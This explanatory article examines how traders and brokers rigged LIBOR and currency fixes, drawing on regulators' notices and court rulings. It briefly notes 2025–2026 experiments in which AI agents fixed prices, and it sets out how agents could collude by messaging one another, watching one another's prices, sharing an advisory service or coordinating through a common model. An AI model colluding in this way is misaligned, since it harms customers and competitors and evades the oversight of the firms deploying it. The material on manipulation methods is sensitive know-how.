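# How misconduct norms spread across competing organisations and AI agent populations

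## What is a financial benchmark, and why would rivals rig one together?

A financial benchmark is a published rate or price that people use to settle contracts. Two companies that want to bet on future interest rates, or insure against changes in them, need a number that neither controls. When their contract falls due, they look up the day's figure and one pays the other. The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate (LIBOR), its euro counterpart EURIBOR and the WM/Reuters currency rates served this purpose on a very large scale in the 2000s.

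According to regulators in several countries, traders at competing banks tried to move these numbers between about 2005 and 2013, and in many cases helped one another do it. A network around yen LIBOR became the best-known example. Courts have since quashed most of the criminal convictions, so it is important to specify who made each finding. The episode has recently also become a point of comparison for AI systems. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, AI agents fixed prices when they were supposed to compete.

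### Two benchmarks built on judgement

LIBOR measured, roughly, what a large bank would pay to borrow from another bank without putting up collateral. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran it. Each morning a panel of banks sent in figures, called submissions, for up to ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths, from overnight to a year. The employee who chose a bank's figure was called the submitter. The data company Thomson Reuters ranked the submissions, threw out roughly the top and bottom quarter, and averaged the rest to get that day's rate, known as the fix.

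After regulators fined Barclays in June 2012, the British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator, to review LIBOR. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts worth at least 300 trillion dollars referred to the rate. Most of that was interest rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays LIBOR. The 300 trillion is the sum on which the parties calculate interest, and very little of it changes hands. But LIBOR also set the interest on about 10 trillion dollars of syndicated loans, and on mortgages and student loans. Dollar LIBOR accounted for 59 per cent of LIBOR's use in swaps and floating-rate notes, and yen LIBOR for 27 per cent. The last dollar LIBOR panel stopped in June 2023.

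A LIBOR submission was a bank's estimate of the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable amount just before 11 am, if it asked for offers and accepted one. The bank did not need to have borrowed anything, and often it hadn't. In many currencies and loan lengths, banks lent one another very little, so the submitter had to infer a rate from other market activity. There was no standard procedure for checking submissions, as HM Treasury pointed out, so outsiders could not tell a false submission from a poor estimate.

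EURIBOR worked in a similar way but had a much larger panel. In *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, the finance researchers Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) counted 43 banks on it in June 2012, compared with 18 for dollar LIBOR and 7 for Australian dollar LIBOR. The calculation dropped only the highest and lowest 15 per cent of submissions. EURIBOR banks also answered a different question. They estimated the rate at which one "prime" bank would offer euros to another, so submitters were guessing about a hypothetical bank instead of their own.

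That difference matters for one of the two motives that HM Treasury described. LIBOR submissions were public, and a bank that reported high borrowing costs in a crisis looked weak, so banks had a reason to submit rates below their real costs, a practice known as lowballing. A bank can lowball alone, and a whole panel can do it at once without communicating. The other motive was profit on contracts that the bank's own traders held. Britain's Financial Services Authority found both motives at Barclays, and also found that Barclays had tried to influence other banks' EURIBOR submissions.

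### A benchmark built on trades

The WM/Reuters fix is a set of exchange rates, which for the main currencies are based on actual trades. The 4 pm London rate is by far the most used. In its case against Citibank, the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, explained that the calculation covered trades on an electronic platform from 30 seconds before the hour to 30 seconds after (*Final Notice*, 2014). The rate was the median of those trades, as Mondaq's *US, British and Swiss regulators fine five banks for their conduct* explains.

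Investment funds relied heavily on the 4 pm rate. A fund that tracks an index of foreign shares wants to exchange currency at the same rate the index uses, because any other rate makes its returns drift away from the index. So it asks a bank to deal at the 4 pm rate. *Foreign Exchange Benchmarks* (2014), by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes how orders built up shortly before 4 pm at dealers who had agreed to trade at a rate that had not yet been set.

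Suppose some of a dealer's clients want to buy 500 million euros at the fix and others want to sell 300 million. These orders offset each other except for 200 million, which the dealer must buy in the market and then sell to clients at the fix. If the dealer pays 1.3000 dollars per euro on average and the fix comes out at 1.3010, the profit is 200,000 dollars. The dealer's own buying pushes the rate up. Some of this is unavoidable, and the Financial Conduct Authority accepts that a bank managing its risk honestly may gain or lose. The misconduct begins when the dealer times the buying to raise the fix.

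A submitter could shift LIBOR by typing a different number, but a dealer who wanted to shift the currency fix had to trade real money against everyone else trading in the one-minute window. Working with rivals helped in both cases. In the currency market, that meant pooling orders, or at least knowing whether other dealers had orders to buy or sell. The Financial Stability Board recommended widening the window, and WM did so in February 2015.

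### Moving a trimmed average

A single bank could move LIBOR, contrary to a common belief, even though the calculation discards extreme submissions. Suppose sixteen banks submit rates from 0.50 to 0.65 per cent, in steps of 0.01. The calculation drops the four lowest and four highest, and the middle eight average 0.575. If the bank at 0.50 submits 0.65 instead, its submission is still discarded, but the middle eight now run from 0.55 to 0.62 and average 0.585.

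| | Dropped at the bottom | Counted | Dropped at the top | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original submissions | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.575 |
| Bank at 0.61 submits 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.53 to 0.60 | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.565 |
| Banks at 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61 all submit 0.50 | 0.50 four times | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.545 |

In the second row, the false submission drops out, but it takes up one of the four places at the bottom and so pushes the bank at 0.53 into the eight that are averaged. Replacing 0.61 with 0.53 lowers the total of those eight by 0.08, so the fix falls by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. When three banks do this, the fix falls by three basis points.

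On a contract for 10 billion dollars, one basis point is worth a million dollars over a year, or 250,000 dollars over three months. Lowering LIBOR by one basis point shifts that money from the party receiving LIBOR to the party paying it. Real positions could be far larger. Eisl and colleagues cite Deutsche Bank's calculation that, on 30 September 2008, it stood to make or lose 68 million euros for each basis point that LIBOR or EURIBOR moved.

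One bank could therefore act alone, and had reason to, but trimming limits how far it can move the fix. For the bank at 0.61, submitting 0.10, 0.50 or 0.53 has the same effect. Only a second bank can produce a second basis point, and with three banks the same contract yields 750,000 dollars. Some banks cannot lower the fix on their own at all. The bank whose honest figure is 0.50 is already among the discarded four, so if its traders want a lower fix, they need help from a bank with a higher figure.

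Whole subsets of the major banks could have colluded on LIBOR and Euribor despite their conflicting interests, economists at the University of Amsterdam and the German Institute for Economic Research showed. They also found that the rates remained vulnerable even after reform, according to the university's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017). Many people had thought the conflicts ruled out a broad cartel, because a trader who pays LIBOR wants it low, one who receives it wants it high, and the two may well work for different panel banks. The finding leaves open what any particular bank did.

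### How much could one bank, or three, have moved the real rates?

Eisl and colleagues put numbers on this using the submissions that banks actually made between January 2005 and June 2012 for three-month loans. For every day in the sample they took the lowest submission, replaced it with the highest and recalculated the fix. They then repeated the exercise with the lowest two and the lowest three. The averages, in basis points, were these:

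| Benchmark | Panel in June 2012 | One bank | Two banks | Three banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 | 2.42 | 3.47 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| EURIBOR | 43 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

How far the rate moved depended a great deal on panel size, but in every row three banks together moved it slightly more than three times as far as one bank did. This is probably because submissions are more spread out towards the ends of the range, so each additional bank brings a more extreme figure into the calculation.

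The averages also combine two very different periods. Three banks could have moved dollar LIBOR by only 0.16 basis points before July 2007, but by 2.15 from then on. Banks' submissions had spread apart in the crisis, so a manipulator could move the rate further. Around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, the highest and lowest dollar submissions were more than 100 basis points apart.

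These figures estimate the potential effect of false submissions. A jump from the bottom of the panel to the top is about the most a bank could do without standing out, and a cautious submitter would have done less. The method also treats the recorded submissions as an honest baseline, though some may already have been false.

Sources disagree on whether using the median of banks' submissions, instead of a trimmed average, would have made LIBOR harder to rig. HM Treasury rejected the median on the ground that it would make manipulation by a single bank more rewarding. Eisl and colleagues found the opposite for dollar LIBOR, where the median cut one bank's average effect on the rate from 0.45 to 0.27 basis points. Their evidence is better because they ran the calculation on seven years of submissions. But when three banks on the Australian panel of seven or eight acted together, the median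 did worse than the trimmed average (3.82 against 3.47 basis points). None of the formulas they tried could keep the effect of three colluding banks small on a panel of that size.

### Norms, and the ways competitors collude

The arithmetic gives a trader a reason to want help from another bank, but it doesn't explain why someone there would help on a day when they had nothing to gain and something to lose. They may have expected a favour in return later, or helping may have become normal.

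In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work, people follow a norm conditionally. Bicchieri and Sontuoso write in *Game-theoretic accounts of norms* that the preference to conform depends on believing both that others conform and that others think one ought to. For example, a submitter follows a norm if they adjust a figure for a colleague because they believe that submitters everywhere do so and that the desk would think badly of a refusal. The submitter would stop if they lost either belief.

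Under this definition, a norm can be a bad practice. The people whose approval counts may be thirty colleagues, even if everyone outside the trade would be appalled. Such norms also sustain themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a view of them as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations, in which people conform because they expect others to conform, and so prove one another right. Two submitters who both shade their figures for money, without caring what the other does or thinks, share a habit but not a norm. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what people expected, which rates alone don't provide.

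Collusion is different from a shared norm, since competitors can coordinate with or without one. Explicit collusion involves communication or agreement. For example, two currency dealers might tell each other their orders before 4 pm and agree to buy together. The Financial Conduct Authority found that Citibank's traders had colluded with traders at other firms in attempts to manipulate the fix. Tacit collusion needs no agreement. Two petrol stations across the road from each other might both avoid cutting prices because each has learned that the other matches any cut within the hour. Competition law generally punishes explicit collusion but is hard to apply to tacit collusion, because there is no agreement to find.

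In hub-and-spoke collusion, competitors coordinate through a common intermediary instead of directly. An interdealer broker, for example, arranges trades between banks and so talks to many of them every day. It might pass one bank's wish for a low fix to four others that never speak to one another.

### Why compare traders with AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for instance by setting prices or sending messages. An agent population is a set of agents that interact repeatedly, whether or not they share a model or an owner. If two retailers each had an agent set their prices, the agents would be in much the same situation as the traders. They would work for rivals, interact repeatedly, and each earn more if the other cooperated.

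AI agents can collude by all three routes. They can message one another, watch and respond to one another's prices, and take advice from a common service. They also have a fourth route that traders lacked. If rival firms use the same underlying model, their agents may make the same choice because they are near copies, without any signal passing between them.

The comparison is imperfect because traders, unlike AI agents, had bonuses, friendships and careers, and could go to prison. But Bicchieri's account is based on expectations and on behaviour that depends on them. Experimenters can test for that dependence in AI agents, as nobody could on a trading floor in 2008, by varying what an agent learns about the others' behaviour and opinions and seeing whether its own behaviour changes.

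## How did traders at rival banks come to influence yen LIBOR together?

A trader who wanted a different yen LIBOR could ask the submitter at their own bank, a trader at another bank, or a broker who knew submitters at many banks. UBS traders did all three. The best record of this is a set of notices in which the Financial Conduct Authority (called the Financial Services Authority until April 2013) explained why it was punishing a firm or person. It fined UBS in 2012, and RBS and the interdealer broker ICAP in 2013. In 2019 it banned Terry Farr, formerly of the smaller broker RP Martin, from regulated financial work.

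Tom Hayes, a yen trader at UBS who appears in the UBS notice as Trader A, was at the centre of the network. The UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in 2025, and a jury acquitted Farr and the other brokers accused of helping him. The three firms settled early in return for smaller fines, so no court tested the regulator's findings against them. But the regulator relied heavily on chats, emails and recorded calls from the time, which leave little doubt that traders made the requests.

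### Asking a colleague

Until September 2009, traders on a desk in Zurich chose UBS's yen submissions. The Financial Conduct Authority found that other UBS traders routinely asked them for a higher or lower figure. In January 2007, Trader A asked the manager who oversaw the submissions to keep the three-month and six-month rates up, and the manager replied, "standing order, sir". That spring Trader A needed a low three-month rate instead. Between the end of March and the middle of May, 34 of UBS's 36 three-month submissions were below the published rate.

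On 29 March 2007 the manager told Trader A that UBS's "unbiased contribution" would probably be 0.69 per cent. He didn't mind helping, but he refused to submit a figure seven basis points from the truth, because that could get UBS banned. UBS submitted a figure two basis points below 0.69 per cent.

Requests also conflicted, and one submitter complained that Trader A and a second trader wanted different things. When Trader A thought a request might cost the manager money, he offered a trade that would offset the loss. He made similar offers to traders at other banks.

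Small changes in LIBOR could be worth a lot to a trader. In December 2007 another UBS manager had a position that would gain 2 million dollars for each basis point the three-month rate rose. UBS's submission was then in the bottom quarter, which the calculation discards. The manager estimated that moving it to the middle was worth 500,000 dollars, which implies a rise of a quarter of a basis point in the fix. This is consistent with how the fix is calculated, since it averages the middle eight submissions and raising one of them by two basis points raises the average by a quarter of a basis point. On 17 December UBS raised its submission by two basis points, enough to bring it into the calculation. The next day it cut the submission by ten basis points.

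Traders at RBS had little need to put their rate requests in writing. The Financial Conduct Authority found that in October 2006 the bank seated its derivatives traders with its submitters and encouraged them to share information. Until April 2009 some of those traders also filled in when the usual submitters were away. The regulator counted at least 43 written yen requests to the usual submitters between December 2008 and November 2010. It also found at least 30 to the stand-ins, and 129 that one trader sent to another to pass on. Nobody could count the spoken requests. When a trader asked for high rates one day and lower ones the next in September 2009, the submitter told him to make his mind up, but did as he asked.

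### Asking a rival

Trader A made more than 80 documented requests to traders at four other panel banks, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. These traders often did not choose their bank's submission either, so they passed the request to a colleague who did. Cooperation between two banks therefore relied on submitters who were already willing to adjust a figure for colleagues at their own bank. In April 2007, Trader A asked a trader at another bank whether he had spoken to his "cash boys", meaning the submitters. "Yes u owe me", the trader replied, and gave the two rates his bank planned to submit.

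Trader A gave similar help in return. In January 2007 he asked a trader at another bank for a high three-month submission and offered to return the favour at any time, because UBS's submitters were "pretty accommodating" to him. On several occasions he agreed to pass other traders' requests to those submitters.

According to the summary in the Financial Conduct Authority's RBS notice, outsiders made at least 81 written requests about the bank's yen submissions. The notice's detailed account gives a figure of at least 94, of which a single trader at another bank made 91. RBS took at least three of the requests into account, and the regulator could not tell whether it did the same with the others. RBS traders themselves made only 14 requests, eight to another bank and six to a broker.

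Some of these contacts had once been colleagues. An RBS trader in Swiss franc contracts stayed in close touch with his predecessor, who had moved to another panel bank. The two compared positions, which were often the same, and discussed how to influence Swiss franc LIBOR. Such friendships made it easy to ask for help, but one friend could still need a higher rate when the other needed a lower one.

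Trader A dealt with that conflict through what the regulator called facilitation trades. Suppose a trader at another bank will lose 100,000 dollars for every basis point that the six-month rate rises. Trader A enters into a contract that pays the other trader 150,000 dollars for each basis point of the rise. The other trader now gains a net 50,000 dollars per basis point, and Trader A has given up only a small part of a much larger position.

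The Financial Conduct Authority found, for example, that Trader A needed a high six-month rate on 29 June 2009, when contracts he held, worth 2 million dollars per basis point, would settle. In late June he made a trade with a trader at another panel bank so that both would profit from a high rate. On 29 June the other bank raised its six-month submission, and UBS raised its own from 0.72 to 0.75 per cent. Such a trade is more reliable than a promised favour because the helper also profits.

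### Asking a broker

Brokers could reach banks where Trader A had no friends. The Financial Conduct Authority found that at least four UBS traders made more than 1,000 documented requests to 11 brokers at six firms. Sometimes the broker asked a submitter for a particular figure. In July 2007, a submitter at another bank told a broker that the day's rate made no difference to him, and agreed to submit what the broker wanted. He then asked the broker to make sure Trader A knew, and said he expected a favour in return.

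Brokers could also mislead submitters without asking them for anything. They made "spoofs", false offers to lend or borrow, so that submitters watching the market would see the wrong price. Trader A discussed false offers with one broker at least 12 times between July 2008 and June 2009. Brokers also put false rates on the electronic screens some banks used and skewed the daily forecasts they sent to submitters.

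The UBS notice contains several totals that are easy to confuse:

| Yen requests by UBS traders, 2005–2010 | Documented number | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| To UBS's own submitters | More than 800 | At least 17 UBS staff, four of them managers |
| To traders at other banks | More than 80 | One UBS trader, and at least six traders at four banks |
| To brokers | More than 1,000 | At least four UBS traders, and 11 brokers at six firms |
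| All yen requests | At least 1,900 | |

The summary's figure of 800 covers only requests inside UBS. The figure of 1,900 later in the notice also includes requests to other banks and to brokers. The minimums for these three groups add up to 1,880, which is consistent with 1,900 because each is a rounded figure given as "more than". About 40 people at UBS, including 11 managers, were directly involved in improper requests across all currencies. At least 70 others were included in the open chats or group emails where traders discussed the requests.

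These figures count requests rather than conversations. If a trader asked for a high three-month rate and a low six-month rate in one message, the regulator counted two requests. If a trader just asked for "high", it usually counted three, one for each of the main loan lengths. But it left out oral requests.

### How UBS paid the brokers

On 18 September 2008 Trader A told Farr he would do a huge deal and pay him 50,000 or 100,000 dollars if Farr kept the six-month rate unchanged. Later that day Trader A explained that he would get the money to RP Martin through what regulators call a wash trade, a pair of trades that cancel each other out.

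Farr's colleague found a trader at RBS to take the other side, and the trader was offered lunch for his whole desk in return. UBS and RBS agreed a two-year interest rate swap on 200 billion yen, and then an identical swap in the opposite direction. The swaps cancelled out, so neither bank made a gain or loss on them or took on any risk, but RP Martin, the broker, earned commission on both. The Financial Conduct Authority found that UBS paid 12,805 pounds on each swap and RBS paid 10,244 pounds on one of them. RP Martin therefore received 35,855 pounds, when a typical trade of that kind brought in about 500 pounds.

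RP Martin arranged nine wash trades between September 2008 and August 2009, for which UBS paid it 172,053 pounds and RBS paid 86,098. On one day, a wash trade brought in 84 per cent of the desk's revenue. The RBS notice lists at least 30 wash trades in the same period, but the Financial Conduct Authority seems to have counted each half separately. For 26 June 2009, for example, the RBS notice lists two wash trades and the Farr notice lists one. If so, 16 of the 30 were halves of RP Martin's trades, and the rest probably went through another broker. The regulator concluded that the RBS trader wanted influence with the brokers for various reasons. On 26 June he used it to have a broker ask other banks for lower rates.

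For at least 18 months, UBS also paid a second brokerage firm an extra 15,000 pounds a quarter for a "fixing service". The UBS notice does not name the firm, but some of the same events appear in the ICAP notice. The banks paid for these rewards, whose size depended on what Trader A believed the brokers were doing for him.

That belief was partly false. Farr told the Financial Conduct Authority that he lied to Trader A all the time. Trader A asked for help almost every day, and Farr let him think he would act. Farr often did nothing, and when he did approach a bank, he didn't expect it to make much difference. The payments are therefore poor evidence of how much help Trader A received, though they are good evidence that he wanted it.

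Farr denied that the trades were dishonest. He described them as a top-up for a client who did little business with RP Martin and pestered him with questions all day. The regulator rejected this, partly because Farr had called the trades "a bit dodgy" when he proposed them. Four traders at other banks refused to take part, and two of them agreed with that description. So wash trades, at least, were not accepted by every trader in this market.

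### How a forecast became a "libor service"

The most influential broker in the network, who called himself "Lord Libor", worked on ICAP's cash desk, which arranged loans between banks. He knew many of the people who made yen submissions, and regularly talked to some of them about what they and others intended to submit. Each morning, several hours before the deadline, he emailed his clients a "run-through" of the market, with a suggested LIBOR for each loan length. ICAP had started the email more than a decade earlier, mainly to save its brokers from answering the same question all morning, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4.2.2015* (2015).

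At first, Trader A regularly asked two other ICAP brokers to find out where Lord Libor thought the rates would come out, and used the answer only to decide what positions to take. Around September 2006, the published rates were moving against contracts of his that were about to settle. The Financial Conduct Authority found that he and one of the ICAP brokers then decided to get Lord Libor to change his forecasts. From 17 October 2006, Trader A routinely made such requests. On 24 October he listed several contracts, for 100 or 200 billion yen each, that would settle over the next few days, and asked for the six-month rate to stay high.

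The step from forecasting the fix to influencing it was short. Trader A kept talking to the same brokers about the same rates and changed only what he asked of them. Lord Libor could forecast the fix because submitters told him their plans, and those relationships also gave him a chance to influence them.

His price rose as the requests became more frequent. At first he accepted meals, champagne and a share of some commissions. In April 2007 he complained that he was getting scraps while Trader A got the glory, and threatened that there would be "no more mr libor". From June 2007 to September 2009 his colleagues arranged for him to receive quarterly bonuses of 5,000 pounds, which totalled 50,000 pounds.

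ICAP's brokers had strong reasons to keep Trader A happy. UBS provided about 22 per cent of the revenue of ICAP's yen derivatives desk, and Trader A alone about 12 per cent. He also took the other side of many trades for ICAP's other clients, which earned the firm more commission. He sometimes threatened to take his business elsewhere. The broker who handled most of his requests had no other client, and told the regulator it wasn't realistic to expect him to report Trader A, because he would only have lost the business.

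Trader A sent at least 330 written requests to ICAP, 278 of them to his own broker and only five directly to Lord Libor. The European Commission found that, after pressure from ICAP's compliance staff in late 2007, his broker suggested more careful wording and the two began to call the manipulation "arbi", as if they were discussing arbitrage.

### Why one email could move many banks

Submitters had few loans between banks to go by, especially during the financial crisis, so they relied more and more on brokers. A former yen submitter told the Financial Conduct Authority that most banks preferred to ask a broker where the others would set their rates, and match them. One ICAP broker, and possibly Lord Libor too, believed that some banks were copying the run-through for every loan length, including banks that did not receive it directly. Those banks might have got the figures from a contact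 who had the email, or copied the submissions of banks that followed it.

If all eight submissions that count towards the fix are copied from the broker's email, he can raise the fix by two basis points by adding two basis points to his suggestion. A single bank that adds two basis points to its own submission raises the fix by a quarter of a basis point at most. The broker can do this without any of the eight banks agreeing to it or even knowing that someone wants a higher rate. An investigator who looked only at the submissions would see eight banks moving together and might wrongly suspect them of colluding.

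The example is extreme, and the evidence for copying in practice is mixed. The brokers' beliefs are weak evidence, since they had reason to believe they were influential. On 14 August 2007 one of them wrote that Lord Libor was sending out higher figures than he believed were right, "so hopefully the sheep will just copy". The European Commission observed that some recipients followed the suggestions in a large proportion of their submissions, but this doesn't prove that the email misled them. On most days the broker was trying to predict the rate, and a good forecast will match the submissions even if nobody copies it.

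The email worked only as long as people trusted it, which limited how far Lord Libor could skew the rates he suggested. In June 2007, after a warning that he might lose his bonus, he replaced a suggested six-month rate of 0.86 per cent with 0.865. In September 2007 he thought the three-month rate should be 0.95, but he sent out 0.96 and then a revised email with 0.98. In February 2008 he suggested 0.92, 2.5 basis points higher than the day before. A trader and a submitter at one bank separately asked him where the number had come from, and the submitter pointed out that someone was offering to lend at 0.88. He told both of them a story about market activity. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the story does not seem to have been true.

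Lord Libor told the regulator that he had helped only on a limited number of occasions, and within a reasonable range. The regulator put the number at 20 or more. That is few compared with the 330 requests made over four years, even allowing for those that went to other brokers' contacts or concerned the same day. If he had skewed the email every morning, its readers would probably have stopped using it.

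### Seven small cartels

In the summer of 2009 Trader A combined all these methods in a plan he called "operation 6m". He needed the six-month rate to stay high until about 10 August and then fall steeply. He arranged for UBS and two other panel banks to lower their submissions, and told his ICAP broker. The broker warned that a sudden drop would look "v fishy", especially if all three banks made it together. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, Trader A answered that the banks would take turns lowering their submissions, five basis points at a time. When he went on holiday in August, he left instructions with a junior colleague. UBS's six-month submission fell from 0.72 per cent on 22 July to 0.60 per cent on 28 August.

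The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, treated this network as several separate conspiracies, although it looks like one with Trader A in the middle. The Global Treasurer's *European Commission Fines Banks €1.71bn for Participating in Cartels* (2013) reported that in December 2013 the Commission found seven infringements, each between two banks and lasting one to ten months. The banks were UBS, RBS, Deutsche Bank, Citigroup and JPMorgan, and RP Martin helped with one of the infringements. All six companies admitted involvement and settled, and the fines totalled about 670 million euros, according to EU Reporter.

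ICAP refused to settle. In 2015 the Commission decided that ICAP had helped with six of the seven infringements, and ICAP challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. The dates in the table come from the Commission, and the names and outcome come from the General Court's judgment in *Icap and Others v Commission* (2017).

| Banks | Contacts between the banks | ICAP's part, according to the Commission | Finding that ICAP took part |
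|---|---|---|---|
| UBS and RBS | February to November 2007 | August to November 2007 | Upheld |
| UBS and RBS | May to November 2008 | August to November 2008 | Annulled |
| UBS and Deutsche Bank | September 2008 to August 2009 | May to August 2009 | Upheld |
| Citigroup and RBS | March to June 2010 | March to June 2010 | Upheld |
| Citigroup and Deutsche Bank | March to June 2010 | April to June 2010 | Upheld |
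| Citigroup and UBS | April to June 2010 | April to June 2010 | Upheld |

Trader A left UBS for Citigroup in December 2009, and every pair in the table includes the bank that employed him at the time. He apparently took his contacts with him. The practice also continued at UBS after he left, as ICAP's brokers kept helping another trader there.

Separate cartels fit the evidence better than a single one because many participants saw only their own part. A trader at Deutsche Bank could cooperate with UBS in 2009 without knowing that UBS had worked with RBS in 2007. In five of the six cases, one of the two banks did not know that ICAP was involved. The exception was the case of Citigroup and RBS, which is the closest to pure hub-and-spoke collusion because their traders communicated only through ICAP. The Commission dated the start of that case to 3 March 2010. According to the Financial Conduct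 Authority, a broker who had once worked at RBS asked the bank's submitter that day for a lower three-month yen rate on behalf of a "mutual friend", and hinted at a steak in return.

The structure mattered in court because the Commission had to prove that ICAP knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, that a second bank was involved. The General Court pointed out that a request from UBS for a lower rate did not imply this, since UBS could have been acting alone. For the 2007 case with RBS, the judges found sufficient proof in a chat in which Trader A told his ICAP broker that RBS and UBS were both going high, and that an RBS trader was doing him a favour.

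The evidence for 2008 was weaker. Trader A had told the broker that RBS's submissions would be "low across the board", which might have been his own prediction. The Commission also relied on an ICAP email saying that UBS and RBS had a vested interest in low rates, but it had left out the opening words, in which the writer made clear that this was his opinion. The court gave ICAP the benefit of the doubt and annulled the finding.

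The Commission had also failed to prove how long ICAP took part in three of the other cartels, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The 2017 judgment scrapped ICAP's fine of 14.9 million euros, and the Commission lost its appeal. The Commission later issued a corrected decision that explained the amount more fully and fined ICAP 6.45 million euros for the remaining five infringements, Reuters reported.

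The judges did accept the Commission's view that ICAP, the broker, played a "key role" because of its influence over other panel banks. Without that influence, two banks that aligned only their own submissions would have been much less likely to move the rate.

### How far did the published rate move?

Neither the British regulator nor the Commission had to show that the coordination moved yen LIBOR. Under EU law, an authority can punish some forms of coordination without proving any effect, because they are so likely to harm competition. The General Court agreed that coordinating yen submissions was one of them, because its purpose was to change what the banks paid and received. The court added that even sharing plans for future submissions could give the banks an unfair advantage. A bank that knows where LIBOR is heading can offer better terms on new swaps than a rival that has to guess.

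The British regulator likewise found that the misconduct created a risk that rates would be manipulated. It documented thousands of attempts across the firms it investigated, but it did not need to work out what the published rate would have been without them. The European Commission was more cautious than the British regulator about facilitation trades, finding only that UBS and Deutsche Bank had explored them and may have made a few.

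People involved claimed to have influenced LIBOR. In February 2007 Trader A told a trader at another bank that he was keeping the three-month rate one basis point too high, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. In November 2009 an ICAP broker wrote that they had moved the six-month rate by three-eighths, presumably of a basis point, the night before. But that broker was complaining that UBS wanted to pay ICAP less commission, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Farr admitted lying, which is another reason to distrust such claims.

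Changes in the submissions are better evidence, though they need a baseline too. UBS's six-month figure fell by 12 basis points during operation 6m, but some of that fall might have happened anyway. The exchange of 29 March 2007 is unusually useful because the manager wrote down an honest estimate of 0.69 per cent before UBS submitted 0.67. Those two basis points could have lowered the published rate by at most a quarter of a basis point, which would have been worth half a million dollars on a position like the one Trader A held in June 2009.

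## How did chatrooms turn currency dealers at competing banks into partners?

Trader A had to approach rival banks one contact at a time, or pay a broker to do it. Currency dealers in London spent their days in online chatrooms with rivals, so they could reach several at once. Regulators in several countries found that some dealers used these rooms to share clients' orders and to try to move the currency fix. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2014), examined thousands of suspicious conversations.

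The fullest accounts of the chatrooms are in notices from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan, RBS and UBS a total of 1.1 billion pounds in November 2014. The banks settled, so no court tested the findings in them, and in 2018 a US jury acquitted three dealers of fixing prices.

### What a dealer could do with a rival's orders

A bank wants a high rate at the fix when its clients are buying pounds and a low one when they are selling. A dealer who works alone and whose clients are selling doesn't know whether other banks will also sell, which would push the rate down, or buy, which would hold it up. If dealers at the other banks share their orders, the dealer can guess which way the rate will go and sell before it falls.

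The FCA found that dealers also rearranged their orders to make a move in the rate more likely, and had slang for the methods. Suppose two dealers in a chatroom have pounds to sell and a third has pounds to buy. The third can match the purchase with a seller outside the room, so that the purchase doesn't hold the rate up during the window. Dealers called this "leaving you with the ammo". A dealer with pounds to sell can match them with outside buyers ("clearing the decks"), which removes buying that might have worked against the others, or pass the whole order to another member ("giving you the ammo").

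A dealer can also "build" by agreeing to buy more pounds at the fix rate, usually from banks outside the room. The dealer then has more pounds to sell, and so has more influence over the rate and makes a larger profit if the rate falls.

Matching a buy order with a sell order is a normal way for a bank to reduce its risk, and the FCA accepted that it is not always wrong. But the dealers in these cases chose whom to match with so that the remaining orders would push the rate in their favour.

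### One afternoon at RBS

The FCA's notice on RBS reconstructs one attempt to lower the 4 pm rate for pounds against dollars (the fix). At 3:22 pm a dealer at another bank, Firm A, told a chatroom that it had about 200 million pounds to sell at the fix. The RBS dealer remarked on the size of the order and started to build up volume to sell. By 3:46 Firm A had mentioned another 100 million from a different office, RBS had disclosed 80 million of its own, and Firm B had 60 million to sell. Firm C needed to buy 60 million, so it and Firm B matched their orders. RBS also told a second chatroom, with three more firms in it, that it was getting a lot of orders.

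RBS's clients wanted to sell 202 million pounds more than they wanted to buy. By building, RBS increased that amount to 399 million. It sold most of this on the Reuters trading platform in the ten minutes before the window closed, and the fix was 1.6218 dollars to the pound.

| Period | Pounds sold by RBS | Exchange rate | Rough profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:50:30 to 3:52:10 | 93 million | 1.6276 to 1.6250 | $420,000 |
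| 3:52:10 to 3:59:30 | 74 million | 1.6250 to 1.6233 | $170,000 |
| The one-minute window | 182 million | 1.6233 to 1.6213 | $90,000 |

The last column assumes that RBS sold at a steady pace as the rate fell. It totals $680,000, a little more than the $615,000 profit the FCA gave, but it suggests that RBS made most of its money by selling before the window opened, at rates well above the eventual fix. On another occasion, an RBS dealer thanked a rival for revealing that he was also a seller, because it "helped me go early".

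RBS's effect on the fix is harder to measure. RBS and Firm A made 28 per cent of the sales on the platform in the nine minutes before the window and 41 per cent during it. Some of that selling would have happened anyway, because their clients had real orders. The FCA called this an attempt to manipulate the fix but did not estimate what the rate would otherwise have been. RBS's clients received about 202,000 dollars less for the pounds they sold for each tenth of a cent that the fix was lowered.

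The notices on UBS, Citibank and JPMorgan each contain a similar example. Two of the examples concern the European Central Bank's reference rate, which reflects the market at a single moment, about 1:15 pm in London.

| Bank | Fix | Clients' net orders | Amount after building | Profit | Profit per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | European Central Bank | Sell €86 million | €211 million | $513,000 | $2,430 |
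| RBS | WM/Reuters | Sell £202 million | £399 million | $615,000 | $1,540 |
| Citibank | European Central Bank | Buy €83 million | €542 million | $99,000 | $180 |
| JPMorgan | WM/Reuters | Buy €105 million | €278 million | $33,000 | $120 |

Citibank built up by far the largest amount in euros but made little from it. In the 33 seconds around the fix, it bought 374 million euros, 73 per cent of all purchases on the platform, and repeatedly bid more than the lowest price available. The fix came out at 1.3222, the same rate as Citibank's last order, but the bank had paid nearly that much for many of its euros. UBS, by contrast, had sold a net 132 million euros in the 39 minutes before its last large order.

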